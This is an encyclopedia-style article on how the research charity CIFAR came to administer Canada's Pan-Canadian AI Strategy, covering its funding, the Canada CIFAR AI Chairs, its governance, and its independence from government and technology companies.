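# CIFAR as administrator of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

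## How a research charity came to run a federal program

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy ("the Strategy") is the Canadian federal government's program for building up research, talent and, since 2021, business use of artificial intelligence (AI). The government launched it, the world's first national AI strategy, in the 2017 federal budget with $125 million for research and talent. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a private research charity in Toronto, has run the research and talent part from the start. CIFAR receives the federal money, passes most of it on and makes some of the decisions about who gets it. This arrangement raises questions about how much CIFAR decides, how independent it is of the government and of the researchers it pays, and how it answers for public money.

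Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the Strategy, pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement. This is a contract in which a department funds an outside body for stated purposes, and the body accepts conditions, reports on its work and may face an audit. Most of the money then goes to three AI institutes that work closely with their local universities: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto ("the institutes").

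### What CIFAR is

CIFAR is a federal not-for-profit corporation and a registered charity. It brings researchers from different fields and countries together in programs, usually for five-year terms. CIFAR, which has no laboratories of its own, pays for their meetings and part of their research while they stay at their home universities.

Most of CIFAR's income comes from the federal government. According to its *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025), the charity took in $59.4 million in the year to March 2025. Half of that, $29.7 million, was federal money for the Strategy. Another $11.2 million was federal core funding, which supports CIFAR's own research programs, and $1.6 million paid for a new program on AI safety. Foundations, companies and individual donors gave $10.2 million. The rest came from partner organizations, provincial governments and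 investments.

CIFAR began on a much smaller scale, without federal funding. John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, wanted a Canadian centre for basic research across the sciences and humanities. CIFAR's *Our Story* dates the formal founding to August 1981 and the opening to 1982, the year CIFAR usually gives as its start. The first donors were a winery, a family foundation and an aerospace company, and the Ontario government also gave some early support. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada began funding CIFAR in 1987 and had provided $154 million by 2021, according to the department's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* (2022). That evaluation was the first of two published reviews that cover CIFAR's work on the Strategy.

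### The AI programs of 1983 and 2004

CIFAR's claim to run the Strategy rests largely on two research programs. The first, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, started in 1983 as CIFAR's first program and worked on problems such as computer vision. Its best-known member was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who studied artificial neural networks. These are computing systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples. Most of the field then regarded neural networks as a dead end.

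This program dates from 1983 and Hinton joined it in 1987, but accounts of it mix up the two dates. *It's only impossible until it's not*, a timeline on CIFAR's website, places Hinton in the first cohort of 1983, and the magazine University Affairs described the 1983 group as "built around" Hinton. But the curriculum vitae that Hinton keeps at the University of Toronto lists CIFAR fellowships from 1987 to 1998 and from 2004 to 2014. Hinton also told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that the offer of a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason for moving to Canada in 1987.

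The second program mattered more. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a program on how brains and machines learn to interpret what they see, and CIFAR agreed to fund it. Hinton led it for ten years under the name Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, according to Sandusky's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). It is now called Learning in Machines & Brains. A year after its launch, the program opened a week-long summer school with 28 students, and the school now has more than 2,700 alumni. Hinton, Bengio and another early member, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

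It is hard to say how much of this success belongs to CIFAR, since most of the accounts are CIFAR's own. Sandusky notes that one of the federal granting councils also funded Hinton's early work in Toronto. ISED's evaluators surveyed researchers across all of CIFAR's core programs, and 24% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, while 63% thought it might have happened but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. It is safer to credit CIFAR with good judgment and useful contacts. It funded neural-network research when other funding was hard to find, and by 2016 it had long-standing ties to the leading AI scientists in Toronto and Montreal, and to Richard Sutton in Edmonton.

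### The 2017 decision

By then Canada was losing the people it had trained. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that Hinton had founded with two graduate students. In *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022), Foteini Agrafioti, who heads the Royal Bank of Canada's AI division, describes the "exodus" that followed as American companies hired away students and professors. Cameron Schuler, then executive director of Amii in Edmonton, told University Affairs that the centre had spent 15 years training students who had nowhere in Canada to go.

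According to Hemmadi, university administrators, startup executives and large corporations lobbied the government for AI funding. David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, recalled that the idea met little resistance: "Out of all of the innovation work, it was an easy one to back." The difficulty, he recalled, was satisfying "active regional lobbies" while keeping a single national program. The solution was three hubs, each with a pioneer of the field in its top scientific role. Hemmadi's article, a journalist's reconstruction five years after the event, does not name the lobbying universities and companies or say whether CIFAR was among them.

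CIFAR was, however, involved before the budget. Sandusky writes that in 2016 a group of AI leaders, including Hinton, advised both CIFAR and the government "as they were developing" the Strategy. In CIFAR's own timeline, which omits this stage, the government asked it in 2017 to "develop and lead" the Strategy. CIFAR thus helped design the program it would run, as did at least one scientist whose institute would receive the money.

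The finance minister, Bill Morneau, tabled the budget on March 22, 2017. It proposed $125 million "to launch a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy for research and talent". *Ottawa promises funding to address risk of food contaminated by listeria* (2017), an article in the insurance trade magazine Canadian Underwriter, quotes that phrase and reports that CIFAR would administer the money. A government release eight days after the budget, Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes the Strategy as "delivered through" CIFAR. Both descriptions give CIFAR a smaller role than "develop and lead", the phrase that CIFAR and ISED later used, because leading a program includes having a say in what it should be, while administering it means carrying out what somebody else has set.

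Section 115 of the Parliament of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 2017, No. 1* (2017) allows the Minister of Industry to have up to $125 million paid to CIFAR "to support a pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy". It does not describe the strategy or CIFAR's duties under it. The government first proposed the payment in a separate bill, *An Act respecting a payment* (openparliament.ca, 2017), then moved it into the much longer budget bill.

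Pierre-Luc Dusseault, an opposition member of the House of Commons finance committee, asked why the payment needed legislation when the ordinary spending estimates would have been quicker. Alison McDermott, a director general at ISED, answered that a bill could speed the process and let the government reach an agreement with the recipient. McDermott accepted that raising the measure's profile could also be a motive. The exchange appears in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Finance in the 42nd Parliament, 1st session*.

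Parliament named CIFAR as the recipient in the statute. The public records consulted show no open competition for the role and no published selection criteria. ISED's 2022 evaluation says only that CIFAR "was selected".

The detailed terms went into the contribution agreement. McDermott told the committee that the AI money came under a separate agreement from CIFAR's core funding, with "quite specific requirements" on spending. Core funding could go to researchers abroad because CIFAR's programs are international, but to McDermott's knowledge, all of the AI money would go to Canadian institutions. The department had not written an intellectual property policy itself, so the agreement required CIFAR to draw one up with the institutions that would receive the funds.

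### Why CIFAR and not the granting councils

Canada already had three large federal granting councils to fund university research in health, the natural sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. Their combined budget was $3.6 billion in 2020–21, which ISED's evaluators put at about a hundred times CIFAR's. The councils also had experience with research chairs, which were to take the largest part of the Strategy's first $125 million.

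CIFAR says it was chosen because of its record. Elissa Strome, who directs the Strategy at CIFAR, told a parliamentary committee that CIFAR was asked to lead it "due to this early foresight and our deep relationships", meaning the 2004 program and the people in it. She had put it more strongly in *The Leading Edge*, an article on CIFAR's website (Voinigescu, 2018), saying that the record made CIFAR "the obvious choice". Both statements come from CIFAR itself and were made after it had won the role.

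McDermott told the committee that the councils spend about $3 billion a year on a wide range of researchers, including people at the start of their careers. CIFAR, which then received about $5 million a year in federal core funding, was "very elite focused" and worked to get top Canadian scientists into international networks. Five years later, ISED's evaluators similarly found that CIFAR mainly pays to bring researchers together, while the councils mainly pay for the research itself, including salaries and equipment, and tend to work discipline by discipline.

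That distinction fits CIFAR's older programs well but the Strategy poorly. The chairs pay largely for graduate students and supplements to professors' salaries, which is much closer to what the councils do. The councils' own Canada Excellence Research Chairs program already offered universities $10 million over seven years to attract leading researchers from anywhere in the world. The councils also funded AI researchers, including 43 of the 51 Strategy researchers who answered the question in ISED's survey.

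One person whom the evaluators interviewed argued more convincingly that a general funding body may struggle to find experts who can judge applications in a new field, and that CIFAR concentrates on such fields. This was somewhat persuasive for deep learning in 2017, because the field's leading figures had been meeting at CIFAR's expense for over a decade, but it would become less persuasive once the field had grown.

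Regional politics probably influenced the choice of CIFAR too, although no official has said so directly. In September 2016, another federal fund had given three Montreal institutions $93.6 million for deep learning, according to University Affairs, and people in the other cities were bound to notice. CIFAR already had members in all three cities that would get centres. By working through CIFAR, the government could fund the three centres under one national program without putting any of them in charge of the others.

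There is less evidence about why ISED did not run the program itself. In his public statement at the launch of the Vector Institute, Morneau discussed jobs and skills but gave no reason for working through CIFAR. The 2022 evaluation defends the arrangement in retrospect. Most interviewees called the CIFAR model efficient, citing the organization's small size and ability to adjust quickly, and none proposed another way of delivering the program. Of 58 CIFAR researchers who had also received federal money directly, 47 rated CIFAR as very efficient in the freedom it gave them over how to use funds.

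This is weak evidence on the choice made in 2017. Those 58 researchers belonged to CIFAR's core programs, not to the Strategy, and the evaluators warned that many interviewees helped deliver the programs or benefited from them. People who receive flexible funding are likely to favour it. The evaluation did not compare CIFAR with a version of the Strategy run by the councils or ISED.

### What the Strategy did to CIFAR's income

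CIFAR's revenue averaged $31.7 million a year from 2016 to 2021, according to ISED's evaluation. The strategy was the largest source, at 34.7%. Federal core funding added 20.4%, so the federal government supplied more than half. Private donors gave 17.9%, the provinces 16.8% and partner organizations 6.8%. The rest came from investments.

The average understates how sudden the change was, because it includes years before the Strategy began or when it had barely started to pay out money.

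| Year | Total revenue ($ million) | Federal core funding | Strategy money | Strategy share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19.0 | 5.0 | none | 0% |
| 2017 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 | under 1% |
| 2018 | 30.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 19% |
| 2019 | 46.7 | 7.0 | 22.8 | 49% |
| 2020 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 53% |
| 2021 (nine months) | 30.8 | 6.5 | 15.7 | 51% |

From 2019 onward, about half of CIFAR's income was federal money for the Strategy. Without it, CIFAR would have taken in $19.0 million in 2020, the same as in 2016. CIFAR passed much of the new money on to the institutes, so its income figures overstate how much the organization itself grew.

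CIFAR's core funding also rose. The 2017 budget set aside $35 million for it over five years, an amount that Research Money's *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures* lists separately from the $125 million for the Strategy. CIFAR had to raise at least as much from other sources as it received in federal core funding, and it always did. However, the amount it raised per federal core dollar fell from $3 in 2017 to $1.30 in 2021, partly because a province cancelled a five-year agreement. The Strategy funding had no matching requirement. CIFAR managers told the evaluators that federal support helped them raise money elsewhere because donors and foreign partners saw it as a sign of confidence in CIFAR.

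In 2017 Greg Fergus, a Liberal member of the finance committee, asked McDermott whether the Strategy would need regular new money, as an earlier federal research foundation had. McDermott expected the $125 million to last five years and thought it would "probably prove to be adequate". Budget 2021 renewed and widened the Strategy with $443.8 million over ten years. CIFAR's part of this second phase was a ten-year agreement worth $160 million.

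## What CIFAR administers and what it decides

An organization that "administers" a public program may do up to three jobs: pass money on to recipients someone else has chosen, choose the recipients itself, and set policy by deciding the program's purpose and how to divide its budget. CIFAR passes on nearly all of the Strategy's research and talent money and must approve every Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Its role in setting policy is harder to determine, but formally that role has shrunk since 2017.

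### Where the first-phase money went

CIFAR passed ISED's money to the institutes under a funding agreement with each one. Most of it was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, researchers at the institutes who receive five years of funding.

According to ISED's 2022 evaluation, 93% of the money went to the institutes. CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and its AI and Society program, which looks at the economic, ethical and legal effects of AI. CIFAR had received $66.1 million by March 2021, so these percentages imply about $61.5 million for the institutes and $4.6 million for CIFAR over four years, or a little over $1 million a year for CIFAR. CIFAR used its share partly to hold 22 AI and Society events in that period, eight of them abroad, and to publish 21 reports, mostly on AI's effects on society.

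CIFAR did not pick the institutes, since the government had already settled on centres in three cities. The evaluators do not say how much each institute receives or whether CIFAR or ISED sets the shares, although dividing the money may be one of the largest decisions in the program.

Four years into the five-year program, CIFAR had received only slightly more than half of the $125 million, probably because the number of chairs grew gradually, from 43 in 2018–19 to 105 in March 2021, and each award is spread over five years.

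### How a researcher becomes a chair

The chairs program had a first-phase budget of $86.5 million, or 69% of the full $125 million. An institute nominates a researcher who already works in Canada or whom it hopes to recruit from abroad. The International Scientific Advisory Committee, an outside panel that CIFAR appoints, then reviews the nomination, and CIFAR makes the final decision. The chair lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it.

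The money reaches the chair through the institute. CIFAR's agreements with the institutes allow it to be spent on graduate students, a supplement to the chair's salary, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED's evaluators checked one unnamed institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to graduate students' salaries and training and 40% to salary supplements. The evaluators read this as confirming what interviewees had told them, that much of the funding supports students. The nearly equal share for chairs is unsurprising in a program that competes with technology companies for staff. The other two institutes may spend differently.

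CIFAR selects the chairs, who are free to choose their research topics within those four uses. It may still affect what they work on. ISED surveyed the chairs for its second-phase evaluation, *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), and 65% of those who replied said that CIFAR's networks or programs had influenced the direction of their research. CIFAR also funds some projects directly through its AI Catalyst grants, which require applicants to work with a chair and with people at other institutions.

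Neither evaluation reports how many nominations CIFAR or its committee has turned down. If they accept nearly all nominations, the institutes in effect choose the chairs.

The most recent large group of awards suggests that the institutes have a good deal of influence over who becomes a chair. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that CIFAR named 42 new or renewed chairs at nine universities in May 2026. Three-quarters of the positions were at Amii, whose chief executive, Cam Linke, had said the previous August that the institute was looking for researchers outside computer science. The new chairs CIFAR approved at the University of Alberta included a biologist and a cognitive scientist, consistent with what Amii was looking for.

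The 42 awards cost $24 million, an average of about $570,000 each over five years.

### A smaller share of a larger program

CIFAR administered all of the first phase, but Budget 2021 divided the second into six items and assigned four of them to other organizations.

| Item in Budget 2021 | $ million | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting and keeping academic talent | 162.2 | CIFAR |
| CIFAR's core research programs | 48.0 | CIFAR |
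| Helping businesses develop and use AI | 60.0 | Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute |
| Computing capacity for AI researchers | 40.0 | Digital Research Alliance of Canada |
| Bringing AI products to market | 125.0 | Global Innovation Clusters, a federal program run through five industry groups |
| AI standards | 8.6 | Standards Council of Canada |
| Total | 443.8 | |

Official documents give different figures for CIFAR's part. The six items add up to $443.8 million only if the talent item is $162.2 million, but the 2022 evaluation also puts CIFAR's renewed funding for the Strategy at $160 million. Adding $48 million of core funding to that gives $208 million, the total for CIFAR in both the second-phase evaluation and ISED's web summary, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. None of these documents explains the $2.2 million gap. It could be ISED's own cost of running the program,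 but Hemmadi reports that CIFAR administers the full $162.2 million.

The $208 million figure also makes CIFAR's role in AI look larger than it is, because it includes core funding for programs on subjects such as quantum materials and child development. The government did not count core funding as part of the Strategy in 2017. CIFAR's share of the second phase is 47% with core funding and 36% without it.

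The government kept CIFAR's part of the Strategy at about the same size while expanding the overall program. CIFAR had received an average of $16.5 million a year for the Strategy up to 2021, and an agreement worth $160 million over ten years provides an average of $16 million a year.

The biggest change for CIFAR was in its relationship with the institutes. Each institute can now receive up to $20 million over five years directly from ISED, under its own contribution agreement, to help companies use AI and to turn research into products. The 2024 Fall Economic Statement added $24 million for the three institutes over three years. The institutes may also help hospitals, non-profits and public agencies, according to ISED's public record of this funding. CIFAR does not handle any of this money, so an institute deals with CIFAR about its chairs and with ISED about its work for business.

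ISED's account of who makes policy also changed. The 2022 evaluation still used "develop and lead" to describe CIFAR's role and listed only two tasks for ISED, administering the agreement and monitoring CIFAR's plans and progress. The second-phase evaluation described ISED as responsible for the Strategy's "development, oversight, and coordination" and CIFAR as responsible for "administering the talent and research initiatives".

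CIFAR still has some say over the direction of research. In 2019 it led a task force on AI in health care, which made recommendations on health services, disease prevention and new treatments. When the second phase began, *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) listed health, and energy and the environment, as areas of focus for CIFAR and the institutes. But ISED and the cabinet decide how large the program is and what else it includes.

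### Confusion over the mandate

In the second-phase evaluation of the Strategy, interviewees told ISED that CIFAR coordinates research and talent but has no mandate to coordinate Canadian AI as a whole, and that this caused "some confusion" among stakeholders. The evaluators do not say how many people were confused or what they were confused about.

CIFAR's own publicity may have contributed to the impression that it was in charge of the whole Strategy. Sandusky's 2022 article, on CIFAR's website, lists new commercialization and computing programs among advances "to be implemented by CIFAR and the National AI Institutes". But the computing money went to the Digital Research Alliance, and the commercialization money went to the institutes and the industry clusters. The article mentions working with other partners, but a reader could still easily get that impression. CIFAR also files the article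 under "CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy", as though the program were its own.

The confusion matters because nobody else was clearly coordinating the Strategy as a whole. Interviewees described coordination among its parts as mostly informal and saw the lack of central coordination as a major gap. They wanted ISED to take a stronger role, and nothing in the evaluation indicates that they wanted CIFAR to take one. The evaluators recommended that ISED find ways to improve coordination across the Strategy and the department's other AI programs.

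CIFAR's funding also does not match its role in international work. Interviewees said that debate about AI, especially its responsible development, had become far more international since 2021. CIFAR staff and others told the evaluators that taking part was now essential but had not been fully anticipated or funded in the second phase. CIFAR and other participating institutions were covering the cost from their own budgets.

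The evaluators accepted this complaint and recommended that ISED look for ways to fund CIFAR's international AI partnerships. But they give no figure for the cost, and CIFAR's staff had an interest in making the case. CIFAR's "own budget" also includes federal core funding, so the public may already be paying for part of this work. The complaint is still plausible, because CIFAR was already holding AI and Society events in the United States, Britain and France during the first phase, and demand for such work has grown since.

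### The AI safety program

In November 2024 CIFAR took on another federal AI program. The government gave CIFAR $27 million to run a research program for the newly launched Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), an office within ISED that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests AI systems. According to ISED's public record, the contribution agreement runs from November 8, 2024 to March 31, 2029 and is separate from CIFAR's agreement for the Strategy. The funding comes to about $6 million a year, more than a third of CIFAR's annual funding for the Strategy.

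The government leads CAISI, and CIFAR runs part of its research. In BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy*, Strome supports this arrangement, saying that work with other countries needs "leadership from within the government", along with policy and diplomatic expertise.

The federal record does not show whether CIFAR, ISED or an outside panel chooses the research projects, although it lists the results the department expects, such as useful knowledge for policy makers and more trained researchers. Who chooses matters more here than in the chairs program because a government office that tests AI systems may want answers to particular questions, and researchers who choose their own topics may not provide them.

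### What "AI for All" changed

In July 2025, well before the second phase was due to end, CIFAR and the institutes jointly proposed $434 million in new federal funding, according to *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2026). The request included $186 million to extend the chairs program to 2036, $108 million for commercialization, $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' companies, and $65 million for administration and operations. The government, which decides whether to fund such requests, did not include the proposal in its November 2025 budget and worked on a new national strategy instead.

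The $24 million that CIFAR awarded in May 2026 was the last of its $162.2 million for chairs. Strome told Hemmadi that all existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027 and that CIFAR could renew them without a gap if the government extended the program during the fiscal year.

The government published its new strategy, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* ("AI for All"), on June 4, 2026. It covers much more than research, including online safety, AI training for the public, business use and computing. Apart from the name of the chairs program, it mentions CIFAR only once, in a list of research organizations. CIFAR welcomed the strategy in its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) and described itself as a "core partner" since 2017, a more modest phrase than "develop and lead".

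Three of the commitments in "AI for All" bear directly on CIFAR and the institutes.

The most important change for CIFAR is an increase in the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". The starting figure seems to be out of date, because there were already 143 chairs after the May awards. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses 143, which makes the increase about 57. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports roughly 70 new appointments, which fits a starting figure of 130.

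The government did not say how much it would spend on the chairs or who would run the expansion. At the average cost of the May awards, 57 more chairs would cost about $33 million for one five-year term, and renewing the existing 143 would cost another $82 million. By these rough estimates, most of the money would go to renewals.

Chair appointments still go through CIFAR. In autumn 2026 it announced six new chairs and one renewal. McGill, the Montreal university where two of the new chairs work, describes the awards as part of "AI for All" but does not say how much they are worth. The University of British Columbia also announced a new chair in October (*Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, 2026). CIFAR had committed the last of its second-phase money in May, so it had probably received or been promised new funds, unless it was reusing money from chairs who had left.

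The second commitment is $130 million for commercialization programs at the institutes, including support for researchers who start companies. CIFAR and the institutes had requested $108 million for commercialization. "AI for All" does not say how the money will reach the institutes, but ISED has paid them directly for commercialization since 2021, so the new money will probably bypass CIFAR.

The government also promised $50 million to expand CAISI, for tracking risks, doing technical research and testing AI models. CIFAR could receive some of the research money because it already runs CAISI's research program, but the strategy does not set aside a share for it.

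## Who leads the work, and how independent they are

CIFAR's board of directors governs the charity and chooses its president. The president supervises the executive director in charge of CIFAR's part of the Strategy, and several committees of researchers advise on appointments and programs.

### The board and the president

In July 2026 the board had 17 members. CIFAR's *Leadership* describes them as coming from business, research and the professions but does not state who appoints them. Neither that page nor the biographies in CIFAR's *Board of Directors* identify anyone as a government nominee, so the government probably has no seat of its own.

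CIFAR's board chair is Irfhan Rawji, a venture capitalist who joined the board in 2021. He took over in September 2024 from Bill Young, who had been chair since 2020 and is still a director (Do, 2024, *CIFAR Welcomes Irfhan Rawji as Chair of the Board of Directors*). According to the same announcement, Jason McLean became chair of the audit and finance committee, although Patricia Meredith's biography on CIFAR's website still lists her as its chair.

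Several directors have held senior posts in the federal government. Anne McLellan, one of two vice-chairs, was deputy prime minister from 2003 to 2006. James Moore is a former industry minister, and Marie-Lucie Morin was a deputy minister and national security adviser. They left those jobs long ago, and McLellan and Moore belonged to rival parties. Their experience gives CIFAR a good understanding of how the federal government makes decisions, but the government does not control the board through them.

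The board also picks the president. Alan Bernstein, president since 2012, told the board in autumn 2021 that he would leave at the end of his term. CIFAR (2022) announced in May 2022 that a committee had unanimously recommended Stephen Toope after an international search. Toope, an international lawyer, was then head of the University of Cambridge and had sat on CIFAR's board from 2014 to 2017. He started in November 2022 and was still president in July 2026.

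Both men had ties to the granting councils that the government passed over when it gave the Strategy to CIFAR. Bernstein was the founding president of the health research council, and Toope has served on the board of the social sciences council, according to CIFAR's *Stephen Toope*. CIFAR's leaders came from the same research establishment as the councils, even if CIFAR is smaller and more flexible.

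The board has a formal role in choosing the chairs. When CIFAR (2018) set up the International Scientific Advisory Committee, it asked the committee to recommend to the directors whom to appoint. None of the current directors' biographies describes an AI researcher, so the board probably relies heavily on the committee's judgment.

Two other advisory bodies have similar names. CIFAR's Research Council advises the president on the charity's own research programs, and the CAISI Research Council advises CIFAR on the federally funded AI safety program it runs.

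### Elissa Strome

Elissa Strome has been executive director of the Strategy at CIFAR since January 2, 2018. She has a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of British Columbia, according to Fulbright Canada's *Dr. Elissa Strome*. She reports to the president and works with the heads of the three institutes.

Elissa Strome's job was to carry out the strategy at CIFAR, and she has since led CIFAR's work through the second phase and the addition of AI safety. The government had set the budget and settled on three centres before she arrived. When Bawagan (2017) reported her appointment, CIFAR had already divided its work into four parts: supporting the institutes, creating the chairs, studying AI's effects on society, and building a national research program. BetaKit's *Evolving Canada's AI strategy with CIFAR's Elissa Strome*, the introduction to a 2024 podcast interview, gives her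 too much credit for the design when it calls her "the mastermind behind the strategy".

Strome told the Helmholtz Association, a German research organization, that universities were largely "working in silos" when she started and now form a connected national network (*To make a real impact, we need to become more international*). ISED's evaluators heard a less positive account of coordination across the whole Strategy, although much of that coordination is outside Strome's control.

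Strome also testified to the House of Commons industry committee while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a government bill to regulate AI. In her opening statement, she said that the Strategy had built a deep pool of talent but that Canada had "not kept up" in regulation and infrastructure. She wanted the government to regulate quickly, leave room for the rules to change, hire people who understood the technology, and help companies and public institutions get computing power. She argued that regulation would help Canadian companies by giving them stability and making their products easier to sell abroad. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

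In interviews, she mainly argues that Canada should keep paying for researchers. She told BetaKit that a third phase should continue "deep investments" in research and talent, and said that "with a billion dollars you could do a lot". In March 2025 she told Brooks (2025), in *Looking ahead*, that skilled people were the most valuable part of any country's AI sector. She also called AI safety a new area of focus and said that CIFAR's researchers would complement work inside government.

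By September 2026 she was also talking about Canada's independence in technology. In Be Giant's *An AI expert on Canada’s tech independence*, she said Canada could not match American or Chinese spending and should work with countries such as Germany, France and South Korea. She wanted startups to have enough capital and expertise to grow in Canada.

These positions are close to the government's own. Federal money may have shaped what CIFAR's leaders say, ministers may have listened to the leaders' advice, or both sides may have drawn the same conclusions from events.

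### Independence from the government

Independence here means freedom from a particular party's influence, so CIFAR could be independent of the government while depending too much on the researchers it funds. A person has a conflict of interest when one role gives them a reason to want a certain result in another, even if they always decide fairly. The public record shows several such conflicts around the Strategy, but it does not show that anyone acted improperly because of them.

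CIFAR depends heavily on federal money, which made up 72% of its revenue in the year to March 2025. Excluding the Strategy money, most of which CIFAR passes on to the institutes, 43% of its revenue was still federal. Soon after taking the job, Toope acknowledged in an interview (Hemmadi, 2022, *From Cambridge to CIFAR*) that the organization was "largely supported by the Canadian government" and said it could do more to raise money from donors and foreign partners.

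This gives the government a lot of power over the size and purpose of CIFAR's programs. It has much less power over individual awards, because CIFAR and its outside committee assess the institutes' nominees. No public evidence shows a minister or official trying to influence the choice of a chair.

Dependence could also make CIFAR's leaders reluctant to criticize the government. Strome's testimony is only weak evidence against this. She said that Canada had fallen behind on regulation, but she was supporting regulation the government was already trying to pass. A public disagreement with a minister would be stronger evidence. In its statement on "AI for All", CIFAR welcomed the new strategy and looked forward to working with the government.

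CIFAR's Statement on Institutional Neutrality may be another reason for that caution. Policies of this type usually discourage an organization from taking official sides in political disputes, but they do little about financial dependence or overlapping roles.

One of the firms where Rawji is a managing partner, Realize Capital Partners, manages social finance investments and launched with a $135 million commitment from the federal government. The firm's work has no evident connection to the Strategy, but the commitment gives CIFAR's chair a business interest, as well as a charitable one, in good relations with Ottawa.

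CIFAR also lobbies the federal government. *Stephen Toope*, a page on the unofficial lobbying tracker Lobbied, lists 30 communications on CIFAR's behalf over about a year, the most recent in spring 2026. Those contacted include Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, as well as senior officials and senators. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying requires organizations to register when their paid staff communicate with public office holders about certain matters, so it is normal for a charity that seeks federal funding to appear in these records.

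Toope's name is on the entries, but according to the Registry of Lobbyists' *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*, every such report names the organization's most senior paid officer, whether or not that person took part. Organizations have to file these reports only for spoken communications arranged in advance, so the total leaves out letters and emails. CIFAR and the institutes were seeking $434 million in new funding during this period, so at least some of the conversations were probably about money.

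Strome has more regular access through federal advisory bodies. In March 2025 the government reorganized its Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and created a second body, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that only Strome and Yoshua Bengio had seats on both. The heads of Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute also kept their seats on the council. An undated biography, MaRS's *Elissa Strome*, names her as co-chair of the council's working group on public awareness. She has also advised Health Canada on AI in health and belongs to a joint Canadian-Italian advisory group, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

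The government has good reason to want Strome's advice, since she knows most of the country's leading AI researchers and has run a national program for almost nine years. But these appointments have her advising on federal AI priorities while she runs a program whose budget depends on those priorities. The two roles overlap most in AI safety, where the newer group advises CAISI and CIFAR runs part of CAISI's research.

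The government knows about this overlap, since it chose its advisers and funds CIFAR, and it can allow for Strome's position when weighing her recommendations. In 2025 it also added executives from companies such as Cohere and Canadian Tire to the council, which reduced the share of members who are researchers or their funders. The advisory seats show CIFAR's influence on the government more clearly than the government's influence on CIFAR, although Strome may find it harder to criticize a policy she helped shape.

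### Independence from AI companies

The committee that CIFAR set up in 2018 to assess nominations for the chairs had close ties to large technology companies and to CIFAR itself.

| Member in 2018 | Company post | Other CIFAR role |
|---|---|---|
| Shirley Tilghman (chair) | None listed | None listed |
| Jennifer Chayes | Microsoft | None listed |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | None listed |
| Yann LeCun | Facebook | Co-director of Learning in Machines & Brains |
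| Fei-Fei Li | Google | None listed |
| Antoine Petit | None listed | Member of the Research Council |
| Sebastian Seung | None listed | Adviser to Learning in Machines & Brains |
| Max Welling | None listed | Fellow in Learning in Machines & Brains |

Four of the eight members worked for technology companies, two of them for Google or DeepMind, which Google owns. Only Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, had neither a company post nor another role at CIFAR.

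The companies had a stake in the result because they competed with Canadian universities for the same scientists. Chayes, for instance, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Montreal, where Mila is based. A company employee on the committee might have reason to favour a research partner or to discourage an award that would keep a scientist at a university.

CIFAR also had good reasons to appoint these people. Many of the field's best researchers had moved to companies by 2018, and a committee without them would have known less about the candidates. None of the eight listed a post at Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, so the committee probably had fewer ties to the nominees than a Canadian panel would have had. The committee could only recommend appointments, and no company held a majority of its seats. These were the founding members, and the membership may be quite different now.

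Company ties are also common among the researchers who receive the awards. Of the first 100 people in the alphabetical list of chairs on CIFAR's website, 13 have a company affiliation. Six of these are with Google or DeepMind, and others are with Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. Some affiliations may be out of date, since the list still mentions Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023.

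These arrangements can help the Strategy. A professor who can work part-time for a company has less reason to leave a Canadian university, and students benefit from staying near a leading researcher. But the public then helps fund research by people who also work for some of the world's richest companies. A company job may also affect which problems a researcher chooses or how freely they publish.

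Hemmadi raised this with Toope in 2022. The top scientists at the three institutes all had corporate roles then: Geoffrey Hinton at Google, Bengio at the American software company ServiceNow, and Richard Sutton at DeepMind. Critics had argued that Canadian research money was benefiting foreign technology companies. "I don't think there's a problem," Toope replied. He said that countries everywhere were trying to attract corporate laboratories, which give graduates somewhere to work and show academics what practical problems need solving. Canada had "precious few" large companies of its own that could do the same, and he thought putting up too many barriers would be an "own goal". He also said Canada needed a strategy that would not leave it in that position forever.

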